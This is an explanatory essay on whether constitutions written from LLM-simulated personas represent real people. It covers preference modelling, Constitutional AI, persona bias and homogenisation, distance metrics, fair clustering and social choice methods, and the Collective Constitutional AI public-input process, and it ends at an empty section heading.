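# Do principles written by AI personas represent real people? Persona-generated constitutions compared with human annotators

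## Constitutions, annotators and personas

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers have to decide how it should behave, such as which requests it refuses, how it handles a political argument and how bluntly it corrects a mistake. Some developers write these decisions into a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language that they train or tell the model to follow. Company staff can write the principles, or members of the public can propose and vote on them, as in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. A cheaper method is to tell a language model to play thousands of different people and collect a rule for AI behaviour from each of them. It is not at all clear that rules made this way reflect the values of any real population.

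### How choices and written principles train a model

Human judgement usually enters training as preference data, records of which answer to a prompt an annotator preferred out of two or more. An annotator is a person who compares or rates model answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. A user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben", which is nonsense. One answer apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to describe the problem again in English. The other, which the annotator preferred, picks out the two unknown words and asks for more context.

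Developers use many such records to train a preference model, a second language model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual formulation, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that annotators choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a procedure of trial and reward, to push the original model towards answers that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It normally gives each answer one score for everybody, which averages out disagreements between annotators. Dissatisfaction with this averaging motivates pluralistic alignment, the aim that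 AI systems serve people with differing values.

Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, keeps most of this process but changes who makes the comparisons. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in five steps. Researchers assemble questions that probe some behaviour, and a model writes two answers to each. A feedback model then receives the question, both answers and one principle from the constitution in multiple-choice format. The probability it assigns to each answer, such as 0.8 for the first, becomes the training target. A preference model learns from these comparisons, and reinforcement learning follows as before. People still write the principles, and for the standard constitutional model in the 2023 experiments, human annotators also supplied the comparisons about helpfulness, while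 the feedback model covered harmlessness.

The wording of a constitution only partly determines how a model behaves. Kundu and colleagues also trained a model on the single instruction to do what is best for humanity, and crowdworkers judged it almost as harmless as one trained on more specific principles. The researchers consider it a drawback that such a short text leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. Longer lists also leave decisions to the model, because their principles can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports such conflicts in 15 to 20% of the answer pairs it examined, and finds that general-purpose models and human annotators resolve them differently. Preference models fine-tuned on human choices came much closer to the annotators' priorities. Even a perfectly representative list of principles would therefore not guarantee that a model behaves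 as the people represented would want.

### General and contextual principles

Bell and colleagues distinguish two kinds of principle by their origin. A general principle is a rule about AI behaviour, such as "respect my privacy", that a person states in advance, without reference to any particular answer. A contextual principle is one that someone infers from a person's reaction to particular model answers.

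The inference is risky because a single choice can fit several unrelated principles, and the choice alone doesn't show which one is right. In the glooben example, the annotator's written reasons were about tone, since the other answer came across as "a little snarky" and its request for English seemed dismissive. But the preferred answer was also longer and more specific, so someone who saw only the choice could plausibly conclude that the annotator likes detail.

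The two origins also bring up different concerns. Bell and colleagues counted theme words in the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their choices, and in PRISM participants' descriptions of the values an AI system should follow, which they gave before talking to any of the models in the study. Safety words appeared in 2.5% of HelpSteer2 records and 10.7% of PRISM records, and fairness words in 0.7% and 11.5%. Directness words were more common in HelpSteer2, at 14.2% against 8.3%. Bell and colleagues attribute the gap to what annotators see, because a model that already avoids vile answers gives them no occasion to object to any. That seems right but incomplete, since the two datasets also differ in their participants and in the question put to them, and a keyword count cannot separate these causes.

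A model that plays a person can produce general or contextual principles. It writes a general principle when asked for a rule. It can also act as a simulated annotator by choosing between two answers, and researchers can infer a contextual principle from its choices, just as they can from a human's.

### Five kinds of persona

A persona is a description of a person that a language model is told to play. For example, a researcher might invent Denise, a 61-year-old retired bus driver in Ohio who has looked after her husband since his stroke and does not trust companies with medical records. The researcher tells the model to answer as Denise and state one rule that every AI assistant should follow. The model might reply, "An AI assistant should never pass on what I tell it about my family's health unless I agree." If the researcher repeats this with a thousand profiles and has a model merge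 the rules into twenty, the result looks like a constitution written by a thousand people.

Personas are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) note in *Anamnesis* that surveys have become more expensive, fewer people respond, and some groups are hard to find. They present a free platform for simulated surveys, which they say does not replace studies with human participants. Personas answer within minutes and are cheap to generate. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) spent about $450 on computing for experiments that produced roughly 80,000 invented people. Personas have also moved from market research into model development. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic populations that now supply the preferences and feedback developers used to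 collect from recruited people.

"Persona" covers very different objects, and evidence about one kind does not carry over automatically to another.

The simplest persona is a demographic label. Yu and colleagues give the example "Respond as if you are a 35-year-old Hispanic woman". Researchers can draw such labels in census proportions so that the set reflects a population's make-up, but the individual labels aren't linked to anyone's opinions.

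An invented profile adds details that a model makes up. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes one of a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan, liberal and atheist, who practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. Denise is another invented profile. Collections such as PersonaHub and Nemotron Personas contain very large numbers of them.

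In a life-story backstory, a language model invents a person's life over several paragraphs. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced the method of writing the story first and estimating the person's demographics afterwards, by giving the model the story and asking it survey questions. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) builds each story as an interview. The first question asks for the speaker's life story from childhood on, and each later prompt includes all the earlier answers, which keeps the life consistent. Researchers then pick from the pool a set of stories whose estimated demographics match the population they want.

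The fourth kind, a profile built from a survey respondent's answers, is the first based on real people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built one for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and held back each respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions as a benchmark.

The last kind, often called a digital twin, is a profile of a known individual. Researchers build it from long questionnaires or interviews with that person and test it against the same person. The last two kinds are grounded personas, meaning each is based on a real respondent's recorded answers or profile.

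### Where a model's own tendencies enter

A model may write profiles of people in the population, respond as those people, and merge the responses into a final list of principles, and each step can skew the result.

Amidei and colleagues tested how five models, all since superseded, write personas from very little information. They gave the models 826 sets of answers to a short personality questionnaire and asked for a matching person for each set, including age, race and politics. The questionnaire covers neither race nor politics, but GPT-4o's personas were 99% white and about 0.1% conservative. From the same answers, GPT-4o made 26% of its personas women, while GPT-3.5 made 91%. A model had also generated the questionnaire answers, so there is no true racial or political breakdown to compare with, but having almost no conservatives is hard to reconcile with any country's electorate. *Creating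 and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025), a review of 81 articles, cites a similar case in addiction research, where 86% of the generated personas were based in the United States although the prompts set no country.

Li and colleagues tested how model-written profiles affect simulated votes by varying how much of each profile a model wrote. The simplest personas used only census data on age, sex, race and state. In other versions, a model added income and occupation, then political affiliation and leisure tastes, and finally a free-form description. The more the model wrote, the further left the simulated votes moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and simulated the votes, the shift ended with every US state voting Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. The census-only personas stayed closest to the real result. The pattern held when one model wrote the profiles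 and another simulated the voters, which suggests that much of the shift comes from the profiles.

An accurate profile does not solve the problem, because a model still has to play it. Real people who share a profile disagree a good deal. In the European data of Suchecki and Florès, the attributes in the persona explain 19% of the variance in human answers. The same attributes produce variation in the model's answers equal to 62% of that human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models give the profile's typical answer far too consistently. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) finds the same pattern within small groups. Two personas alike in sex, age, education and region picked the identical pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents from the same group. This tendency of simulated people to differ from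 one another less than real people do is called homogenisation.

Adding detail to personas, the natural remedy, may not work. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared personas that specified only age and gender with progressively more detailed ones. In one large model (Qwen-72B), the average distance between the model's internal representations of different personas fell by nearly 60% as the personas became more detailed. This distance is only a proxy for difference in behaviour, but their behavioural tests also found that pairs of groups that disagree strongly in human data did not reliably disagree when a model played them.

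Merging is the least visible of the three jobs. Bell and colleagues start with human statements. A model rewrites each statement as a principle, software groups similar principles, a model summarises the five nearest the centre of each group, and a scoring rule keeps the best. The summary can easily omit a view near the edge of its group. Their clustering rule for general principles is meant to keep differing value groups in, but they still call the result a candidate constitution that stakeholders should discuss and ratify.

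The loss from merging alone is clearest when the input comes from people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. A specially trained judge model scored the summaries, and its agreement with human raters was moderate (a correlation of about 0.48), so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size. The choice of merging model also matters. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) warns that two models can derive principles with different meanings from the same preference data.

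### Representative of whom, on what, and by which record

Researchers who use personas often leave the population unstated. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, searched the proceedings of leading AI and language-processing conferences from January 2023 to April 2025 for papers with "persona" in the title or abstract. They kept full papers that ran experiments on at least one pretrained large language model. Two team members independently screened every paper, leaving 63 studies.

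Of these, 27 (43%) targeted a "general population". The other 36 had narrower targets, but about seven of them simulated fictional characters. Fewer than half of the studies therefore targeted a specific group of real people, such as the users of one platform, the residents of one country or patients with one disease. Only 22 (35%) discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative. The search term will have missed work that uses the terms "silicon samples" or "synthetic respondents", and the most common task in the set was personalisation, not drafting principles. The review thus describes common practice in the wider field but cannot show how inaccurate any given set of personas was.

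Representativeness here means how closely a set of answers or principles matches the views of a named population, including how common each view is and which views people hold together. A claim of representativeness is incomplete unless it specifies three things.

American adults, the users of a particular assistant and the residents of 28 European countries are different target populations, and a sample can leave unclear which one it represents. Suchecki and Florès drew exactly 500 respondents per country, which suits their comparison of countries but gives a small country the same weight as a large one. They state that their pooled figures do not describe Europe's population.

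Most tests of personas use questions about politics, trust or shopping, and success on those questions is weak evidence about what people want from an AI system that gives medical advice.

The third is the human record used as the standard. It might contain survey answers, choices between model answers, or rules that people wrote in their own words. Each is an imperfect measure of what someone values, and they may conflict. For example, a set of persona-written principles could match what American adults say about privacy but fail to predict which of two model answers the same adults would pick.

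## What representing a range of values means and how it is measured

Suppose researchers ask a population how an AI assistant should respond when a user describes worrying symptoms. Half choose principle A, under which the assistant plainly names the most likely cause. Another 30% choose B, under which it lists several possible causes and recommends seeing a doctor. The other 20% choose C, under which it discusses no causes and sends the user to a doctor. Now suppose a panel of personas answers the same question, and 70% choose A, 28% choose B and 2% choose C. Whether the panel represents the population depends on what the representation is for.

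### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism that a model can have. Each requires something different from a set of principles.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they allow further restrictions such as safety. A set of principles meets this standard if it includes A, B and C, regardless of how many people back each one. The persona panel therefore passes, but it would fail if a later step discarded rare answers. Somebody also has to decide how wide the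 window is. If it is too wide, it produces false balance, where a fringe view gets the same standing as a well-supported one.

A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone requests. The set of principles must therefore include the rules that real people with each requested perspective would endorse, whether a user asks for a group or a viewpoint. Someone who asks for the most cautious approach should get C, not a politer version of A. The developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and defining a group broadly can lead to stereotypes of its members.

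A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. By this standard, a 70/28/2 split of answers is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers because averages hide the spread. They concede that the approach reproduces harmful opinions if these are common, that someone must first choose the population, and that many open-ended questions have no frequency data to match.

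This last standard suits a pool of persona-written principles better than the constitution derived from it. A pool can hold A, B and C in the right proportions, but a model following a constitution has to respond in one particular way in each conversation. If it chose its behaviour at random in those proportions, it would name a likely cause for one user and refuse another with the same symptoms.

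Most research concerns distributional and steerable pluralism, the two forms further from drafting a list. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, sorted 29 works by form of pluralism and by the human population used as the standard, counting a work more than once if it tested several combinations. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. These counts depend on the search rules and are weak evidence of the field's exact make-up. To be included, a work needed an identified group of real people as its reference, because a large number of distinct personas gives no estimate of how common such people are.

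### Distances between two sets of answers

The simplest measure for a single question is total variation distance. With P(y) as the share of people who choose answer y and Q(y) as the share of personas, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

In the example, the differences are 20, 2 and 18 percentage points, which sum to 40. The distance is half of that, or 20 points, which means 20 of every 100 personas would have to change their answer for the shares to match.

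Total variation treats all changes of answer alike. If the answers have a natural order, Wasserstein distance also counts how far each persona would have to move. For answers that are one step apart, it adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(y) − F_Q(y)|

Here F_P(y) is the share of people who choose y or any answer before it, and F_Q(y) is the same share among personas. A, B and C run from least to most cautious. The cumulative shares are 50, 80 and 100% for people and 70, 98 and 100% for personas. The gaps are 0.20, 0.18 and 0, so the distance is 0.38 steps. A different panel that split 50/50/0 would have the same total variation distance of 20 points but a Wasserstein distance of only 0.20, because its only error is to put 20% of answers in B instead of C, one step away. The measure treats the steps from A to B and from B to C as equal, which is a judgement about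 the principles rather than a finding from the data.

Two further measures come from information theory. Kullback–Leibler divergence sums P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)) over the answers, and it becomes infinite if the personas never give an answer that some people give. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The example scores about 0.07, which looks small even though C has nearly vanished from the panel.

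Single scores generally have this weakness. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 10 points, but the model gives no weight to an answer that 10% of the group chose. They recommend reporting how well the model reproduces uncommon answers alongside the overall distance. In the symptoms example, such a report would show that C gets only a tenth of its real share. They also warn that two studies can get different distances from the same model, depending on whether they measure the probabilities it assigns to the options, the answers it gives when sampled repeatedly, or the percentages it states when asked for an estimate.

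### Spread within groups and links between answers

A panel can match the population's overall shares exactly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose the population has two equally large age groups. The younger people split 60/30/10 over A, B and C and the older people split 40/30/30, which averages to 50/30/20. In a new persona panel, all the younger personas choose A and the older ones split 0/60/40, which also averages to 50/30/20. The overall distance is zero, but the distance within each age group is 40 points.

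Variance makes the problem visible. Score A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 for caution. The variance within group g is the average squared gap between a member's score x and the group's mean score m:

V_g = (1/n_g) × Σ (x − m_g)²

The variance of the whole population equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group means. For the real people, the variance is 0.57 within age groups and 0.04 between them, while for the personas it is 0.12 within and 0.49 between. Both total 0.61, so the personas vary as much overall as the people do, but most of their variance is between age groups, and personas of the same age differ much less than real people of the same age. A test that measures only total variance can therefore miss homogenisation within groups.

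Group results also distinguish a model that can be steered faithfully from one that merely reacts to labels. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring the model's distance from a real group before and after it receives the group's label, and subtracting the second distance from the first. Suppose a model with no age in its prompt splits 70/28/2, which is 30 points from the older people, and the label "older" changes its split to 0/60/40, which is 40 points away. Its answers have changed a lot and in the expected direction, towards caution, but the result is −10 because the label made the model represent older people less accurately.

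How answers combine across questions needs its own test. Suppose people are asked whether an assistant should remember earlier conversations and whether it should correct mistakes that a user has not asked about. Real people split 50/50 on each question, and their two answers are independent, so each of the four combinations of answers holds 25% of people. The personas also split 50/50 on each question, but every persona that wants memory also wants corrections, and the rest want neither. Two combinations therefore hold 50% of the personas each, and the other two are empty. The personas match real people on each question taken separately, but the total variation distance over the four combinations is 50 percentage points.

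The correlation for a pair of yes-or-no questions picks this up:

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that answer yes to each question, and p₁₂ is the share that answers yes to both. The correlation is 0 for the people and 1 for the personas. This error matters when a rule involves both subjects. "Remind users of mistakes they made in earlier conversations" would appeal to those who want both features, which is half of the personas but a quarter of the people. Comparisons of real and simulated surveys find such misplaced links between beliefs. Researchers mostly test pairs of questions because the number of possible combinations of answers grows so fast. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are more than a million.

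### Coverage of views in open text

People who state rules in their own words do not choose from a list, so there are no ready-made categories to compare. Wu and Bodhwani use two ratios instead:

coverage = distinct human views that the model's text contains / all distinct human views

validity = distinct model views that people also hold / all distinct model views

Suppose people's statements contain views A, B and C. The list merged from persona statements contains A, B and a rule nobody in the population proposed, that the assistant must first ask the user's age. Coverage is two thirds because the list includes two of the people's three views, and validity is two thirds because two of the list's three items came from people. Both measures are needed because a model could raise coverage by writing longer lists, or validity by repeating the safest view. Counting people as well as views also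 helps, since a list without C covers two thirds of the views but 80% of the population.

Coverage depends on sample size, and a small sample is more likely to miss C when the shares are skewed. If researchers collect one principle from each of 20 real people, the chance that nobody mentions C is about 1%. With 20 members of the 70/28/2 panel, the chance is 67%.

Both ratios depend on deciding when two sentences express the same view, and a language model often makes that decision. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from the debate site Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each in five ways in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, models had to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph that mixed several, and they tended to count too many. An automatic judge with this fault would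 treat paraphrases as separate views and make a repetitive set of persona principles look varied. The test passages are partly machine-written, so the size of the error may differ on text that people wrote themselves, but scores from an automatic judge still need a human check.

### People as the standard for accuracy

How often personas predict their human counterparts' answers is the wrong measure of how well they represent a population. Suppose a modeller knows only that the population splits 50/30/20 among answers A, B and C. The best guess for every individual is then A. A panel that always answers A is right for 50% of individuals, but its unanimity puts it 50 percentage points from the real distribution. A panel that draws its answers at random in the proportions 50/30/20 is right for only 38% of individuals (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but it reproduces the population's shares. Scoring by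 individual accuracy would therefore favour the unanimous panel, even though it represents the population less well.

Richer profiles reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because Suchecki and Florès found that people who share a profile still disagree. No persona built from that profile could predict how they disagree, but a good panel should still contain that disagreement. We can check this by measuring how often two members give the same answer. Two random people from the example population agree 38% of the time, while two members of the 70/28/2 panel agree 57% of the time.

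People also change their own answers. Suppose that when researchers repeat the symptoms question two weeks later, 80% of people choose the same principle as before. A persona that matches the first answers 68% of the time then reaches 85% of people's own consistency. This ratio somewhat overstates the persona's performance, because always guessing A would score 50%. The persona gains 18 of the 30 points between that guess and people's consistency, or 60%. A predictor can also score higher than people's self-consistency. Someone who gives one answer nine times out of ten will match their own earlier answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always names their usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

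Wu and Bodhwani point out that asking people the same question more than once also helps separate disagreement between people from change within one person. A single survey mixes the two. Some of the variation that personas lack may therefore be people wavering or clicking carelessly, and a panel without that variation would lose little. A study that asked each person only once cannot show how much of the gap this explains.

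The human shares are also estimates. Two random samples of 100 people from the same 50/30/20 population differ by about 8 points of total variation on average by chance, and two samples of 1,000 differ by about 2.4 points. A panel that differs by 8 points from a survey of 100 people is therefore about as close to it as a second survey of that size would be. The 20-point gap in the example is much larger than these chance differences, but many gaps measured in small subgroups are not.

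### Filling ten places in a constitution

Even a perfect record of opinion has to be turned into a list of principles. Suppose the camps supporting A, B and C each propose ten principles on various subjects, everyone approves only their own camp's proposals, and the constitution has room for ten. Real camps share many principles, but nearly any sensible rule would select those first, so this extreme case isolates what happens to the principles they don't share.

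The simplest rule takes the ten principles with the most approvals, all of which come from the largest camp. Proportional representation gives each of the three camps places according to its size, for a split of 5/3/2. A third rule protects the worst-off camp by maximizing the smallest number of places any camp receives. With ten places, that minimum is three, and giving the spare place to the largest camp produces a split of 4/3/3.

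| Rule | Places for A/B/C, real population | Principles the average person approves | Places for A/B/C, persona panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 10/0/0 | 5.0 | 10/0/0 |
| Proportional representation | 5/3/2 | 3.8 | 7/3/0 |
| Worst-off group first | 4/3/3 | 3.5 | 4/3/3 |

Selecting principles by approvals maximizes average satisfaction but leaves half of the population without any principle they approve of. If the rule also required support from more than half, no principle would pass among the real people, but all ten of A's would pass on the persona panel with 70% support, a majority that doesn't exist among the real people.

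Proportional representation carries the panel's errors into the constitution, and the C camp loses both of its places. Protecting the worst-off group is unaffected by wrong shares as long as the panel includes every camp, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the camps. Wu and Bodhwani note that under equal weights, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If an analyst divided A's supporters into two camps of 25% each, the two camps together would hold at least four places and possibly six. The opinion platform Polis instead favours statements that win support in all of its opinion groups.

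### Proportionally fair clustering

The camps in the example are labelled, but real statements are not, and a method that finds groups in the data can determine who counts as a group without anyone noticing. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) sets out a rule that needs no labels. People are points in a space, and the distance between a person and a possible centre, here a principle, measures how badly the principle represents that person. If n people share k centres, any n/k of them are entitled to a centre. A choice of centres is fair unless some group of at least n/k people are all closer to the same unused centre than to their nearest chosen one.

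K-means, a clustering method that minimises squared distances, can break this rule badly. Chen and colleagues imagine placing three parks among two dense city districts and one sprawling suburb, each with a third of the residents. K-means puts two parks in the suburb, where distances are long, and makes the two districts share the third. Similarly, in a set of principles, two large groups with distinct, tightly held views could get less representation than one group whose members phrase their views very differently from one another.

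Their algorithm, Greedy Capture, draws a circle around every possible centre and enlarges all the circles at the same speed. As soon as a circle contains n/k unassigned people, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns them to it. The circles around open centres keep growing, and any unassigned people they reach are assigned to those centres. The process ends when everyone has a centre. A perfectly fair choice of centres does not always exist, but the algorithm guarantees that no other centre would cut the distance for every member of an entitled group by a factor of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

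This guarantee does not ensure a 5/3/2 split. In a population of 100 with ten places, Greedy Capture opens one centre each at A, B and C, which gives everybody a principle at distance zero. The other seven places could all go to C's principles and the guarantee would still hold. Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) identified this gap in *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, using an example with 10,000 people at one point and 1,000 at another. With 11 centres, the earlier rule permits one centre for the large group and ten for the small one, because it depends only on each person's nearest centre. Aziz and colleagues therefore require that a group at a single point, if large enough to be entitled to ℓ centres, gets the ℓ nearest ones. They extend this to people who are close together but not identical, and prove that some choice of centres always meets the stronger standard.

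Their method gives each of the 100 people one unit of imaginary money, and a principle costs n/k, or ten units. The circles grow as before, and a principle is selected once the people inside its circle have ten units left between them, which they then pay. A's 50 supporters can buy five principles, B's 30 can buy three and C's 20 can buy two. On a persona panel of 100, A's 70 supporters buy seven and B's 28 buy two. C's supporters have only two units, so they cannot buy a principle on their own. The last principle is bought with those two units and the eight that B's supporters have left.

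Both methods assume that distance in the chosen space reflects how well a principle represents a person. For text, a model usually computes these distances. If the model places sentences close together because they share vocabulary, it could put "always mention a doctor" next to "never mention a doctor". The guarantee would still hold, but it would apply to groupings that mean nothing to the people involved.

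### Generative social choice

Clustering selects from principles that somebody has already written, but the best compromise may be one that nobody proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement. It also uses the model to write, for a set of people and a number r, a new statement whose r-th highest rating in the set is as high as possible. With 100 people and ten statements to choose, r is ten, and the process runs as follows.

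1. The model writes the statement that some ten of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. The statement joins the list.
3. The ten people with the highest predicted ratings for it are matched to it and leave the pool.
4. The process repeats with those who remain until the list has ten statements.

In the example population, this gives five statements for A's supporters, three for B's and two for C's. Fish and colleagues prove that no group of at least n/k people can be ignored, in the sense that there is no statement, written or unwritten, that all of them would rate at or above some level while each rates their own matched statement below that level.

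The proof assumes the model does both jobs perfectly, so the researchers tested how close GPT-4o came. They surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and asked the model to predict each person's rating of a statement from their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. The average error was 0.93 on a seven-level scale. Where two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The full process then produced five statements, and in a new sample of 100 residents, 84 said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a strong result for a single, heavily debated subject on which many Americans already have a settled view, but it may not carry over to questions about AI behaviour that people have never considered.

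Scale is also an obstacle, because the model must read about everyone in the set before it writes. Fish and colleagues show that no process can keep the guarantee if the model can only consider groups slightly smaller than n/k. They also show that a random sample is enough if opinions have some regular structure, and that its size need not grow with the population. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), extends the approach to statements of varying length and tests it on proposals for improving a city and on drug reviews.

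In the abortion study, the model extrapolated from real people's words. The proof would also hold for invented personas, but it would protect groups on the panel, including any that exist only on the panel. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) work out how much errors in simulated people weaken a proportional guarantee in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. In their scheme, a version of the purchase method selects a few simulated people from a large pool, and a model consults them to answer a contentious question.

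They treat preferences and responses as directions and measure disagreement as an angle. Suppose a large group's members all lie within an angle β of some response. With perfect simulations, the group can claim its proportional number of responses, each within β of at least one member. If a simulation can miss its person by up to α, and the fast predictor that chooses whom to consult can be wrong by up to η, the guaranteed angle widens:

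guaranteed angle = β + 2α + 4η

If β is 10 degrees, α is 15 and η is 5, the bound is 60 degrees. Satisfaction in this model is the cosine of the angle, so the guaranteed satisfaction falls from 0.98 to 0.5. α is the largest simulation error for anyone in the pool, so one badly simulated person is enough to weaken the bound for everyone.

The proofs apply to random samples of real people, each with their own simulation. The experiments drew on 310 participants' views on the 2024 US campus protests and on users of a Reddit advice forum. The researchers had no access to people's true preferences, so they used the simulated responses in their place, which assumes α is zero. Their selection method represented the simulated pool better than k-means or random choice did. They did not test whether the pool resembled the participants, which is the larger uncertainty for persona-written principles.

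### What accurate personas would leave undecided

If the panel matched the population in its shares, within-group spread and combinations of answers, the resulting 5/3/2 constitution would represent opinion fairly. It would still be ambiguous as an instruction, because a model following it would have to respond to a user with chest pain, and the ten principles support three different responses. Generative social choice avoids this problem by matching each person to one statement, whereas all the principles in a constitution apply to everybody.

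*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter that favours one of two model responses, so the principles need their own voting rule. If the largest group decides, A's principles win every three-way dispute and C's two principles have no effect on the result. If trainers instead draw one principle at random for each comparison, C's principles apply to a fifth of the comparisons. But a preference model trained on all the comparisons still assigns one score to each response, and may well settle on the behaviour that the largest group wanted.

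Voting can also produce a list that contradicts itself. Suppose the example population votes on three statements: that an assistant should discuss possible causes of symptoms, that teenagers should get the same treatment as adults, and that an assistant should discuss possible causes with teenagers. A's supporters accept all three. B's supporters accept only the first, because they want stricter rules for teenagers. C's supporters accept only the second, because they want equal treatment but no discussion of causes. The first statement gets 80% and the second 70%. The third follows from the first two but gets only 50%, so it fails under a rule that requires more than half. The adopted constitution is therefore inconsistent, even though each group's views are consistent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects constitutional AI to judgement aggregation, the study of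 this problem, and lists the choices that a constitution leaves open: whose principles it includes, which conflicts it addresses and what breaks a tie.

Better simulation would not settle those choices, because an accurate panel would show the same 50/30/20 split whether C's supporters got none, two or three of the ten places. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that AI developers usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all, and that how much weight each group gets is itself a decision. They argue that people should make that decision democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

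## Constitutions written with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then trained a language model on the result. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on public input of this kind. The American list seems the natural human standard for judging persona-written constitutions, which imitate such an exercise without the people. But the researchers made decisions at every step between the participants' opinions and the finished list, and some of those decisions limit what the list can represent.

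### Who took part

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. Its tools did not allow a quota for race. Candidates answered two screening questions about what they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what they had read in the news in the past four months. Only those who picked generative AI both times could take part. Pilot runs without this screen had attracted more spam.

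Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can easily have heard of ChatGPT without having recently read about AI and discussed it, so the eligible group was probably a good deal smaller. (According to the paper's main text, either reading or discussing was enough, but the appendix says participants had to have done both.) The quotas made the participants resemble American adults in age and income, but the screen excluded adults who didn't follow AI closely enough to talk about it with people they knew.

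### Proposing and voting on Polis

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which lists the resulting principles, quotes the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each statement. The researchers changed the standard set-up so that people could propose a rule only after casting 30 votes or voting on every available statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

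The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on, and because people in pilots without examples had proposed rules that were out of scope. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The researchers tagged eight as potentially controversial, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and a statement that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might offend.

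Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper reports an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is 38 each. There were 34 votes per submitted statement, so the reported average probably comes from dividing by the number of statements instead of people. This error is harmless, but a second is more misleading. In one place, the paper gives the number of submitted statements as 275, which is the number left after moderators removed about three quarters of them.

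Many of these removals were probably uncontroversial. The researchers had decided in advance to remove duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive content, irrelevant statements and statements too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." Irrelevance was harder to judge. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything, so the developers' view of what was feasible in 2023 limited what the public could decide. But whether an AI system should inform on its users is a real question about its behaviour, and an AI agent with access to email could now do it.

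### Group-aware consensus

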